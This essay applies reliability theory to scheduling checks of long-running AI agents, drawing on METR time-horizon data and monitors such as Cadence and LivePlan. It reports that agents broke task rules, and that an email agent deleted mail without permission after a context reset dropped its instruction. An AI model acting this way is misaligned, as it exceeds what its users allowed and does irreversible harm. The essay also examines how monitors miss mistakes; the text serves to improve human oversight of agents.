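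This persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard. The shape was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The change makes a large difference to predicted success on tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's 50% horizon. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies a success rate of 93% on six-minute tasks and 0.1% on ten-hour tasks. With a shape of 0.6, the rates are 84% and 6%.

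Ord also had doubts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, so Ord expected its shape to be closer to the human one. Its estimated shape was about the same as for other models, which puzzled Ord, who thought noise might be the cause.

A more serious problem is that the Weibull curve fits no better than METR's own curve, the log-logistic $S(t) = 1/(1+(t/t_{50})^\beta)$. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted the data better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others. The two curves are almost identical for medium-length tasks but differ greatly for very short and very long ones. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's.

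The argument for early checks depends on this poorly measured end of the curve. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the hazard falls about 6.3-fold between minute 1 and minute 100. It falls only 2.6-fold with a log-logistic curve that has a 50% horizon of one hour and $\beta = 1$. If $\beta$ is above 1, the log-logistic hazard rises at first. Zhao estimated a $\beta$ above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's first data release, including GPT-5 and o3, but for only one of 20 in the second.

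### How far to shift the checks

If the Weibull estimate is right and the hazard falls 6.3-fold, the best checking density falls about 2.5-fold under the square-root rule. The next table applies the rule to a 100-step run with five checks. The calculation assumes that the same shapes hold when time is measured in steps, that half of all runs would finish without a mistake, that checks are perfect, and that a step carries the same risk when the agent redoes it.

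| Weibull shape | Fall in hazard, step 1 to step 100 | Checks after steps | Expected steps redone | Expected steps redone with even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6-fold | 18, 38, 58, 79, 100 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| 0.6 | 6.3-fold | 13, 32, 53, 76, 100 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| 0.37 | 18-fold | 10, 26, 47, 72, 100 | 12.5 | 15.8 |

For the shapes that Hamilton found in the best models, moving the checks forward saves at most about one step in a run of 100. Moving them too far forward is worse than not moving them at all. With a shape of 0.6, the opening example's schedule of checks after steps 5, 12, 25, 50 and 100 would lead to about 20 redone steps, because the final check covers half the run.

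Even an agent with a shape parameter of 0.37, the human value, should have its first check at step 10 rather than step 5, because the hazard starts very high but falls quickly.

### What METR's later data show

Hamilton repeated the analysis in February 2026, after METR had released new data, and found no real changes. A month later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared curves on about 230 tasks, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted that family's results from the rest. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve predicted about equally well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which fits Hamilton's finding that the curve's shape hardly depends on the model's strength.

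METR also found that a few failures on tasks that should be very easy for a model can strongly affect the curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the fitted curve became much steeper, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very short tasks would also lower a fitted Weibull shape, because they raise the estimated early hazard, even though failing a two-minute task is different from going wrong in the first two minutes of a day's work.

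The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. This noise tends to flatten the curve, which would make the hazard appear to fall faster than it does.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let a task's difficulty for AI vary more freely with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely increased with length among tasks that take a human 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily among shorter and longer ones. If success stays nearly level over that range and then declines, the hazard per human-minute must be low within the range and higher after it. A single Weibull shape parameter would hide this pattern.

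Zhao looked for a falling hazard within tasks using METR's repeated runs of each agent on the same task. The method compares the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, which helps to separate changes during a task from differences between tasks. No model's 95% interval for the shape parameter lay entirely below 1.

When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, the interval lay entirely above 1 for each of the five strongest models in the first data release, which would mean a rising hazard. The second release gave mixed results, and none of its ten strongest models had such an interval when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. These results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as an equal spread of difficulty among long and short tasks. They don't rule out a falling hazard,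 but they remove much of the support that METR's data seemed to give it.

### Mistakes that enter early

The second argument starts from the timing of mistakes in failed runs. The coding agents in *Failure as a Process* typically made their decisive error about a quarter of the way through. Wang and colleagues found an even earlier median in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, their study of 95 failed runs. Most came from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents answer research questions. Claude read the complete record of each run and filled in a 38-field form, marking the earliest fault that led to the final failure, and then the symptom.

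In the 88 runs from Who&When, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of all 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. In one run, a verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the contrary evidence was already there when the fault entered, so an early check could often have found it.

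However, the gap of 0.67 does not measure how long these faults stayed hidden, because Wang and colleagues placed the symptom at the point where the agents gave their failing answer as final or the run ended. An early fault in a failed run is therefore nearly always followed by a long gap, even if the evidence against it appeared one step later. In 16 of the 29 runs by one of the two main systems, a content filter crashed the run and the harness then produced an answer by itself, so the crash determined where the run ended.

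The early median is also less firm than it looks:

- The annotator was a language model, and Wang and colleagues had no human annotators apply the same protocol. They could compare its choices with existing human labels for the decisive mistake in the 88 Who&When runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. The model's choice was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11.
- The instructions asked for the earliest contributing fault, which favours early steps.
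- Most of the runs were short. The median was 33 steps for one of the two main systems and 9 for the other, and 0.18 of a nine-step run is about step 2.
- All the runs had failed, so they don't show how often agents took the same kind of early risk and got away with it.

A constant hazard would also produce early mistakes, but perhaps not this early. Suppose every run has 100 steps, the hazard is constant and a third of runs finish without a mistake. In the runs that fail, the median first mistake then comes at about step 37. If only 5% of runs finish without a mistake, it comes at about step 21. About a third of the coding runs in *Failure as a Process* succeeded, so a decisive error a quarter of the way through is earlier than a constant hazard would suggest. This is some evidence for a falling hazard, although a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

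Mistakes can cluster late in a run as well as at the start. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated 2,790 runs by agents that search for information and write an answer. They divided each run into stretches of work with a single purpose, such as planning, searching or writing up. In failed runs, the first errors were most common in the earliest and latest parts. Searching was frequent but relatively safe, while making decisions and writing the final answer had much higher error rates. Checking such an agent only at the start would miss the later cluster.

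### Does an early mistake cost more?

If every check is perfect, the number of steps the agent must redo after a mistake depends on the length of the gap between checks, not on how much of the run remains. With a perfect check every 20 steps, as in the opening example, the agent redoes 20 steps whether it made a wrong assumption at step 10 or step 70 of a 100-step run. Early mistakes seem to deserve more checks because an assumption made at step 10 can affect 90 later steps, compared with 30 for one made at step 70, but those figures count the steps a mistake could spoil if nobody caught it.

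The argument is stronger when checks are unreliable. Suppose each check has an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake. After a mistake at step 10, the agent works for about 29 more steps on average before a check catches it or the run ends, compared with 20 after a mistake at step 70. But the late mistake is more likely to end up in the finished work, because it has a 25% chance of passing the two remaining checks, while the early mistake has a 3% chance of passing all five. Unreliable checks therefore increase both the work wasted after early mistakes and the number of late mistakes that go undetected.

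If every check relies on the agent's wrong assumption, as the billing agent's own tests would, the early mistake affects the rest of the run. The owner then needs a different kind of check, because running the same tests earlier would still miss the mistake.

A missed mistake also makes rollback less useful. If the check at step 20 misses a mistake made at step 10 and the check at step 40 catches it, returning to the state approved at step 20 won't remove the mistake. The owner has to go further back, which requires knowing where the mistake began.

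The step where a run went wrong is hardest to find when the mistake came early. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested a system for finding the decisive error in 102 failed runs by coding agents. Depending on the underlying model, the system identified the exact step in 54–57% of cases when the error came near the middle of the run, but in only 19–26% when it came in the first fifth. When a run goes wrong at once, there is no earlier sound work to compare with what follows. Of the wrong guesses, 81% were too late, often because the system picked the step where a flawed plan first had a visible effect. An owner who relied on a late guess would probably not roll back far enough.

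Experiments on reasoning give conflicting evidence about which errors do more damage when nobody checks. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a small reasoning model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average when its first reasoning step was wrong. Harder questions are likely to cause errors in both the first step and the final answer, but the drop was large even among questions of similar difficulty, from 33% on easier ones to 43% on harder ones. This is still a correlation, because the model made these errors itself rather than researchers inserting them.

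In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered a number in correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a 7-billion-parameter model continue from there. In four-step solutions, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points after an error in step 2, 30 after one in step 3 and 52 after one in step 4. A model can still correct an early error in later steps, whereas an error in the last step may go straight into the answer. However, the paper's appendix reports drops of 60 to 62 points for numerical errors at all three positions, which contradicts the main result.

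A study of medical reasoning, *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), also found that late errors did more damage. Measured quality was 0.477 when correct steps came before wrong ones and 0.540 when wrong steps came first.

These chains are much shorter than most agent runs, and the model can reread all of its work at any point. An agent that has written ten files on a wrong assumption has more to undo. But the experiments show that an agent with many steps left has more chances to correct an error, as well as more work that the error can spoil. In *Failure as a Process*, most successful runs included at least one error that the agent recovered from.

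### Checking the plan

The best reason to check early is that rollback can't repair a bad start. The annotating model classified restoring the agent's state as sufficient in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, mostly because the agent would have followed the same bad plan or instructions again. When the model placed a fault earlier than the human labels did, it was usually because the plan or the list of known facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the step that people had labelled as decisive only acted on it.

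Some of these faults were there before the team started work. In ten runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled description of the task or a different task. Everything the team did afterwards could have been correct for the task it received. Comparing that task with the original question would have exposed the problem at once. Wang and colleagues estimate, again only from reading the records, that settling the goal and the acceptance criteria at the start would have helped with 67% of the failures.

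Suppose one plan in five is wrong, a check of the plan catches half of the wrong ones, and the check takes as much work as five steps. If a wrong plan would otherwise be discovered only at the end of a 100-step run, the check saves $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 10$ steps on average, so it is worthwhile. If the ordinary check after step 20 would always have revealed the flaw, checking the plan saves only two steps and isn't worthwhile. The value of checking a plan therefore depends on what later checks compare the work with, because checking only whether the agent has followed its plan will never reveal a mistake in the plan itself.

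*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents' actions, notes that checking a whole plan lets the owner reject or revise it before the agent does anything irreversible. But this requires a complete plan, and many agents decide what to do as they go. Checks during the run can handle such agents, but they can't assess actions the agent hasn't chosen yet.

Some evidence suggests that models can use criticism of a plan. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes a program that represents a plan as a network of linked tasks and looks for faults in it. The program was trained on correct plans with errors deliberately added, and its feedback helped language models correct their plans. It checks only the plan, without any results from the tools the agent would use.

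A small experiment in *VReAct* (2026) was less encouraging. A language model acting as judge rejected all five plans it saw, and the system then treated each question as a single task. Across all versions of the system, only one of the 12 runs that executed a plan answered correctly, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. The judge was probably right to reject these plans, but a rule against planning would have had the same effect. The system also allowed only 12 steps, so a four-part plan had three steps per part, too few to retry a failed search. The plans might have done better with more steps.

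A plan check also comes too early to catch what an agent misunderstands once it starts work. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent had to set up a shared folder. Its first command failed because sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, and built it in the wrong place. Its plan had been reasonable, and it made the false assumption only after that command failed. An owner who expects such problems could add a check a few steps into the run, when the agent has looked around but hasn't built much.

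If most of the extra risk comes from a bad plan or a false first impression, the owner needs one or two more checks near the start. After the work passes them, the usual reasons for even spacing apply to the rest of the run, unless there is separate evidence that the hazard keeps falling.

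## The case for scheduling by the run's condition

Every schedule so far sets checks by step number. But two runs of the same agent can be in very different condition at step 50. One agent may be testing a finished program while the other tries the same broken command for the tenth time. If the owner can tell these runs apart, they can use the result of each check to decide when to check next, or whether the run needs a repair.

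### Machines with visible wear

In the classic model, an inspector finds a machine either working or broken, so a pass shows only that it has survived so far. Many machines wear out gradually, though, and an inspector can measure the wear. Engineers call it condition-based maintenance when they use such measurements to decide when to repair and inspect a machine.

Castro and Landesa (2024), in *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times*, model a component that develops cracks at random times. The cracks grow, and each new one makes the others grow faster. The component fails when any crack reaches a critical length. If an inspector finds a crack longer than a lower limit $M$, the owner replaces the component as a precaution. Otherwise, the time until the next inspection is

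$$\max\left(T_r,\; T\,k^{N}\left(1 - \frac{w}{M}\right)\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of cracks, $w$ is the length of the longest, $T$ is the interval for a component without cracks, and $k$ is a number below 1. $T_r$ is the minimum time the owner needs to prepare an inspection.

In one of their examples, $T$ is 3,000 hours, $T_r$ is 1,000 hours and $M$ is 5 mm. With $k = 0.9$, a component with two cracks, the longer measuring 1 mm, gets its next inspection after 1,944 hours. With four cracks, the longest measuring 3 mm, the formula gives 787 hours, so the owner waits the minimum of 1,000 hours. A component that never cracks keeps its 3,000-hour interval however old it is.

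Grall, Dieulle and colleagues (2002), in *Continuous-time predictive-maintenance scheduling for a deteriorating system*, found that a policy of this kind cost less than the classic ones. This result is partly guaranteed, because their family of policies includes the classic ones as special cases, so the best policy in the family can't cost more than the best classic one. If inspections and precautionary replacements are both expensive, the best policy is close to replacing the machine at regular intervals. For agents, the size of the owner's gain matters, and it depends on how well a check can measure a run's condition.

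A run's condition does seem to be measurable. In most of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the chance of success fell over several steps, somewhat like wear. But unlike a crack, which never shrinks, a run's condition can improve, because an agent can recover from its mistakes.

Suppose half of an agent's runs are healthy, with an error rate of 0.5% per step, and half are troubled, with a rate of 4.5%. Each step takes one unit of work and each check takes five. Checks are perfect, and the agent rolls back when one fails. If the owner can't tell the runs apart, the best interval is 11 steps, and the average is 1.98 units of work per step kept. An owner who could tell them apart from the start would check healthy runs every 29 steps and troubled ones every 8, which would lower the average to 1.85 units.

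So even perfect knowledge of a ninefold difference in hazard saves only about 6% of the work if the owner uses it just to time the checks. Using it to intervene could save much more, because a repair that turned a troubled run into a healthy one would cut the work per step from 2.35 units to 1.36.

### Cadence

Cadence, the monitor whose pilot study appeared in the opening section, does both. In the pilot, more frequent advice helped on tasks the agent had failed alone. On tasks it had already solved, the success rate stayed at or above 88.28% at every interval. Wang and colleagues concluded that unhealthy runs need frequent checks and healthy ones don't. However, they sorted the tasks by outcome, which an owner learns only at the end, and a scheduler has to judge a run's health during the run.

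Cadence's first check comes at step 5. A second language model reads the task, its own earlier advice, the steps since the last check and the action the agent is about to take. It then gives one of two verdicts:

- If the agent is on track or has made only minor slips, the action goes ahead, the monitor adds some advice, and the interval grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20.
- If the agent is stuck, is repeating a failed approach or is about to make things worse, the monitor discards the action and has the agent choose again with its guidance. The interval returns to five steps.

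A healthy run therefore has checks at steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45 and 60. If the verdict at step 32 is severe, the next checks come at steps 37 and 44 instead. The checks on a healthy run get further apart over time, which is the opposite of the advice for an ageing machine.

Wang and colleagues tested Cadence on 300 bug-fixing tasks. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the monitor used GPT-5.2, both well behind current models. The researchers also tested Cadence's two kinds of intervention with fixed intervals, which helps isolate the effect of the scheduler.

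| Monitoring | Tasks solved | Checks per task | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.00% | 0 | 1.42 |
| Advice only, every 5 steps | 34.00% | 10.1 | 1.75 |
| Both interventions, every 3 steps | 45.67% | 12.5 | 1.18 |
| Both interventions, every 5 steps | 42.00% | 8.0 | 1.20 |
| Both interventions, every 7 steps | 33.33% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Both interventions, adaptive (Cadence) | 42.33% | 5.9 | 1.03 |

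Cadence solved 25 more tasks than the monitor that gave advice every five steps. A fixed five-step interval with the same interventions solved only one task fewer than Cadence, so nearly all of that gain came from the interventions. The scheduler's contribution was to reach the same success rate with about a quarter fewer checks and 15% fewer tokens. Checking every three steps solved ten more tasks than Cadence, but that difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.24$).

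The best evidence for the scheduler is its comparison with a fixed schedule of one check every seven steps. The fixed schedule used about as many tokens and slightly fewer checks, but solved 27 fewer tasks. Some of this gap may be noise, since a drop in success of nearly nine points between intervals of five and seven steps is odd.

Unlike the seven-step schedule, the adaptive one reacts to the verdicts, and it also starts earlier and then spaces its checks further apart. A fixed timetable of checks at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45 would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one, so their result could support checking most often at the start as well as following the run's condition.

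Cadence also raised a second coding agent's success rate, from 24.00% to 39.67%. It helped the first agent less when that agent used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. The success rate rose only from 48.33% to 53.00%, and token use rose by about a third. With this model, the agent also finished in about half as many steps, so the monitor had fewer chances to intervene.

### Warning signals

One way to reduce model calls is to watch for signs of trouble with simple rules and call a model only when a rule fires. LivePlan, a monitor that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, looks for actions that repeat in a loop and for runs that stall in one phase of the work. It needed only 2.2 model calls per task. With LivePlan, the first agent, which types free-form commands, solved 26.67% of tasks, fewer than with advice every five steps. The second agent, which chooses from 11 defined tools, solved 35.33%,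 more than with advice alone at any fixed interval. The rules probably work better with the second agent because a program can recognise its actions more easily.

In a pilot on 300 tasks, LivePlan's rules never fired in 35 of the 152 runs that failed. In those runs, the agent had changed the wrong code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the problem. An agent can make such mistakes while working steadily and never repeating itself. The rules fired in the other 117 failed runs, but that doesn't show how well they predict failure, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often the rules fired in successful runs.

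The fullness of the context is another signal that a harness can measure with no extra work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied the length at which the harness replaced the context with a summary, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Their agents spent hours replicating research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can each read about a million tokens, barely changed.

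For these models, a context of 300,000 tokens was not in itself a sign of trouble. But the experiment had only a few tasks per benchmark and never filled more than 38% of the models' capacity. A higher limit also means fewer summaries, so a small harm from longer contexts could have cancelled a small benefit from losing less information.

A model that reads the record can detect more than a simple rule can, but it often misses problems, as the monitor in *Failure as a Process* did. Wang and colleagues had two experts examine 284 tasks that agents failed despite Cadence. Better checks would have helped these agents more than better timing. The experts blamed the monitor for 58% of the failures, mostly because it misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor guidance. Bad timing accounted for only 8%, all in short runs that ended before the first check. In another 39%, the agent accepted good guidance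 but didn't carry it out fully.

Misleading verdicts do more harm under an adaptive schedule, because every mild verdict also postpones the next check. The billing agent that assumes the wrong time zone at step 20 looks healthy. If Cadence's monitor misses the mistake each time, it will check the run six times between steps 21 and 96, compared with 15 on a fixed five-step schedule. An owner can limit this risk by lowering the maximum interval, or by scheduling a few checks of a different kind that happen regardless of the monitor's verdicts.

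### The context reset as a repair

A check can also lead to maintenance. If an agent gets worse because its context is crowded, a reset might make it as good as new. Reliability engineers have studied how much different repairs restore a machine's condition. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) reviews the main models.

After a perfect repair, the machine has the hazard of a new one. After a minimal repair, it works again but has the same hazard as just before it failed, like an old car with one new hose. Brown and Proschan (1983) assumed that each repair is perfect with some fixed probability and minimal otherwise.

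Kijima (1989) allowed for repairs in between by giving the machine a virtual age. A machine with virtual age $v$ has the hazard of a new machine that has reached age $v$ without failing. Suppose a machine had virtual age $v$ after its last repair and has since worked for a time $X$. Kijima's two models give its virtual age after the next repair as

$$\text{Model I: } v + DX, \qquad \text{Model II: } D\,(v + X),$$

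where $D$ lies between 0 and 1. In Model I, a repair can undo only damage that has happened since the last repair. In Model II, it can also undo older damage.

The next table applies these models to an agent whose hazard rises by 0.02 percentage points with every step of age. The harness resets the context every 50 steps, and $D$ is 0.4. Each cell shows the hazard per step just before and just after a reset.

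| Reset after step | Perfect | Model II | Model I | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0% → 0% | 1.0% → 0.4% | 1.0% → 0.4% | 1.0% → 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% → 0% | 1.4% → 0.6% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| 150 | 1.0% → 0% | 1.6% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 1.2% | 3.0% → 3.0% |

Unless repairs are minimal, the hazard rises between resets and drops at each one. Under the square-root rule, checks would get closer together before each reset and spread out again after it. With perfect resets, the owner could repeat the same 50-step timetable throughout the run. In Model II the hazard's peaks soon reach a steady height, but in Model I they keep rising, so checks would have to become more frequent from one reset to the next.

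Lindqvist points out that a lower virtual age makes no difference if the hazard is constant. This may be why Salle and colleagues found no benefit from frequent resets. With the limit at 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models averaged 15 to 28 resets per run, compared with at most two at 380,000. If crowding had harmed GPT-5.4 much in this range, the extra resets should have raised its scores.

Frequent resets made things worse for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context. Its score at replicating papers was about 0.60 with a limit of 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 with a limit of 160,000. Its results declined after about eight resets. Reliability theory calls a repair that makes a machine worse "worse-than-old". In *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010), such a repair leaves the machine with a higher virtual age than it had before.

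Age zero is not always the best age, because some machines are more likely to fail when new or old than in mid-life. *Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (2012) defines a perfect repair of such a machine as one that returns it to the end of its risky early period. Agents may also have a risky early period, while they are learning how their environment works. A good reset would remove clutter and keep what the agent has learned. But *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summaries in coding tools compress even the agent's latest insights so heavily that it has to rediscover them.

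### What a summary leaves out

The agents that Salle and colleagues tested could reread their own files after a reset, so they seldom lost track of their work, but they did lose their instructions. In the program-building task, the prompt set three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one. The harness requested a summary that kept the user's constraints, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. That average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

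Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These differences may explain part of the rise over a run, because the models that lost more rules also produced more of the late summaries. But losses do tend to accumulate, since each summary draws on the previous one and a missing rule can't be recovered. In this respect a reset adds to an agent's age, even if it relieves the crowding.

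Losing the rules didn't explain why some agents broke them, because the cheating in these runs began before the first summary. An experiment with an email agent gives better evidence that lost instructions change behaviour. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before a reset. After a reset and a message telling it to carry on, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30.

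The message to carry on may have contributed, because the agent hadn't received it before the reset. When the message also repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Repeating the instruction helped a lot but didn't prevent all the deletions, perhaps because some summaries had also changed the task, which one described as deleting promotional emails and spam.

Summaries also omit instructions from real users. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which the users had stated 269 constraints before a reset. The summaries omitted 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the requirements for what to build from its files, but the other instructions may exist only in the conversation.

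Summaries can also introduce errors. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The harness reset the agent's context after it had finished the first file. The summary listed the task as removing the function everywhere, so the agent did that and broke the program. Such additions were less common than omissions, which accounted for roughly 90% of the failures that summaries caused in the paper's tests.

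### Checking before and after a reset

Just before a reset, a reviewer can still check the full record. Suppose the billing agent's harness resets the context after step 50. The summary might state that the database stores times in the local time zone, without showing that the agent never verified this. A reviewer who reads only the summary has less reason to doubt the claim, and so does the agent. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the model that writes the summary may also add a plan of its own, which the agent then can't distinguish from an established fact.

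But a check before the reset can't find errors that the summary introduces. Chen and colleagues measured how soon these errors affected what the agent did. In web research, 97% of the observable effects appeared in the first step after the reset. In coding, 60% appeared in the first step, 88% within three steps and 96% within six. With delay times this short, an owner who wants to catch the errors early has to check almost immediately after the reset.

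Their system, Slipstream, finds many of them before the reset takes effect. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues for a few steps with its full record. A judge then compares the summary with those steps. If the summary lacks something the agent relied on, the system repairs it before the agent uses it. Slipstream raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points in every combination tested. When the system skipped the judge and accepted every summary, the gain almost disappeared. The agents used small open models, and in the coding tasks the harness reset their context after only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so a frontier agent with rarer resets may gain less.

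A check soon after the reset is worthwhile if, on average, it saves more work than it takes. Suppose a run of 100 steps has a reset after step 50 and checks after steps 25, 50, 75 and 100. An error introduced by the summary would waste 25 steps. If Chen and colleagues' coding figures apply, an extra check after step 53 would cut the waste to 3 steps in 88% of cases. If that check takes as much work as five steps, it saves work overall only if more than a quarter of summaries contain a harmful error. Comparing the summary with the old record might take only as much work as one step. If the comparison catches 80% of the errors, it saves work overall when more than 5% of summaries contain a harmful error. Slipstream's judge rejected between 5.4% and 8.5% of summaries in the coding tasks.

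This calculation counts only wasted steps, so it understates the value of a check when the agent could do something irreversible, such as deleting emails. Watching the first few steps may not be enough in such cases. If a summary omits the rule "don't email customers", nothing looks wrong until the agent has a reason to email one, perhaps a hundred steps later.

An owner can avoid much of this problem by keeping the instructions out of the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's constraints and attach them to the context after each reset. Ordinary summaries preserved 17% of the constraints on average. With the separate list, more than 90% survived, and the models complied with them in 93% to 96% of tests.

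## Why measured error rates change when the agent does not

The case for checking early relies on data in which the hazard seems to fall, and the case for checking more often late in a run relies on error rates that seem to rise. Both patterns can appear even if an agent is as likely to make a fresh error at its last step as at its first. The measured rate can fall because riskier runs fail early and drop out of the count, and it can rise because earlier errors cause later ones.

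### Aircraft that seemed to improve

The classic example of a misleading fall in failure rate comes from the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet aircraft. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, analysed the times between their failures. Each aircraft's failures, taken separately, fitted a constant hazard, which was higher for some aircraft than for others. In the pooled data, however, a system seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last repair, because the long intervals came mostly from the more reliable aircraft. Mixing different constant hazards always produces this apparent fall.

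Lindqvist reports that the data covered 17 systems on Boeing 720s. If all the aircraft had shared one constant hazard, a pattern as strong as the pooled one would have been unlikely ($p = 0.007$). Lindqvist's analysis confirms that the aircraft differed, but also finds that failures became slightly more frequent as an aircraft got older, by about 12% with each doubling of age ($p = 0.022$). The pooled data therefore suggested improvement in machines that were, if anything, wearing out. The pooled trend is measured against time since the last repair, while the increase in failures is measured against total age.

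### Reliable and error-prone runs

The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose half of an agent's runs have a 1% chance of a mistake at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. No run gets better or worse. The table shows 1,000 runs up to their first mistake.

| Steps completed | Reliable runs still clean | Error-prone runs still clean | Pooled hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
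| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 452 | 174 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 409 | 61 | 2.2% |
| 40 | 334 | 7 | 1.2% |

An owner who can't tell the two kinds apart should still use the pooled figure. After 20 clean steps, 470 runs remain, and about ten of them will make their first mistake at the next step. That number is the same whether the agents have improved or the worst runs have dropped out. The classic model's cost formula also uses only the distribution of failure times, not the reason for it. If the owner kept assuming a hazard of 5.5% because no single run changes, the square-root rule would lead them to check about twice as often after step 40 as the remaining risk justifies.

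The reason the pooled hazard falls matters once the agent rolls back and continues. The hazard falls only among runs with a clean record. Error-prone runs that fail a check keep going, so half of all the runs that reach step 50 are still error-prone. If the owner has to fix the timetable before seeing any results, equal gaps between checks are best for both kinds of run and therefore for the mixture.

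An owner who can use the result of each check to schedule the next one should do so. Suppose the first check comes after step 10, and redoing the work doesn't change whether the run is error-prone. If the run passes, the chance that it is error-prone drops from 50% to 28%, and the hazard is 3.5%. If it fails, the chance rises to 87% and the hazard to 8.8%. If a check takes as much work as five steps, the next one should come roughly ten steps after a pass or five after a failure.

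If each run really became safer as it went on, a failed check at step 10 would be no reason to watch step 40 more closely, and a fixed schedule with more checks at the start would be right. The same measured curve can therefore support two different schedules.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

A run may be error-prone because of the task or because of something that happens during that attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using collections in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times.

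One study examined programs that predict during a run whether it will fail. Researchers usually score such predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and published predictors often score 0.85 to 0.94.

A predictor can get such a score without using any information from the run. In one example, an agent attempted two bug-fixing tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that rates every attempt at the second task as risky scores 0.90 overall. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same rating.

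In the large collections, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between different combinations of task and model. A predictor that used only each combination's failure rate scored up to 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, the predictors based on the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55.

The signal sometimes grew as a run went on. In 63,657 runs by Llama 3 models that all lasted at least ten turns, the score within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The same runs were measured at each point, so the rise can't be due to shorter runs dropping out. In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed near 0.5 through turn 20. In a third collection, which covered 17 models, failures also tended to be harder to predict in stronger models.

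So an owner can probably learn more about a run's hazard from the task than from the agent's first few steps. It makes sense to choose a shorter interval for a difficult task before the run starts. But these predictors mostly relied on the record of the run, and testing the work itself may reveal more.

The study also found a problem with measuring progress as a share of the finished run. One predictor scored 0.63 within tasks when given the first 25% of each run, but 0.57 when given a fixed number of turns of similar length. Final run length alone scored 0.61, and a checkpoint at 25% reveals that length. During a live run, nobody knows whether step 20 falls in the first third or the last, so findings about the "last third" of runs are hard to turn into an inspection schedule.

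### Short tasks and long tasks

METR's time-horizon data don't include the same task at two lengths, so they can't directly measure the hazard within a run. They also have the same mixing problem as the aircraft data.

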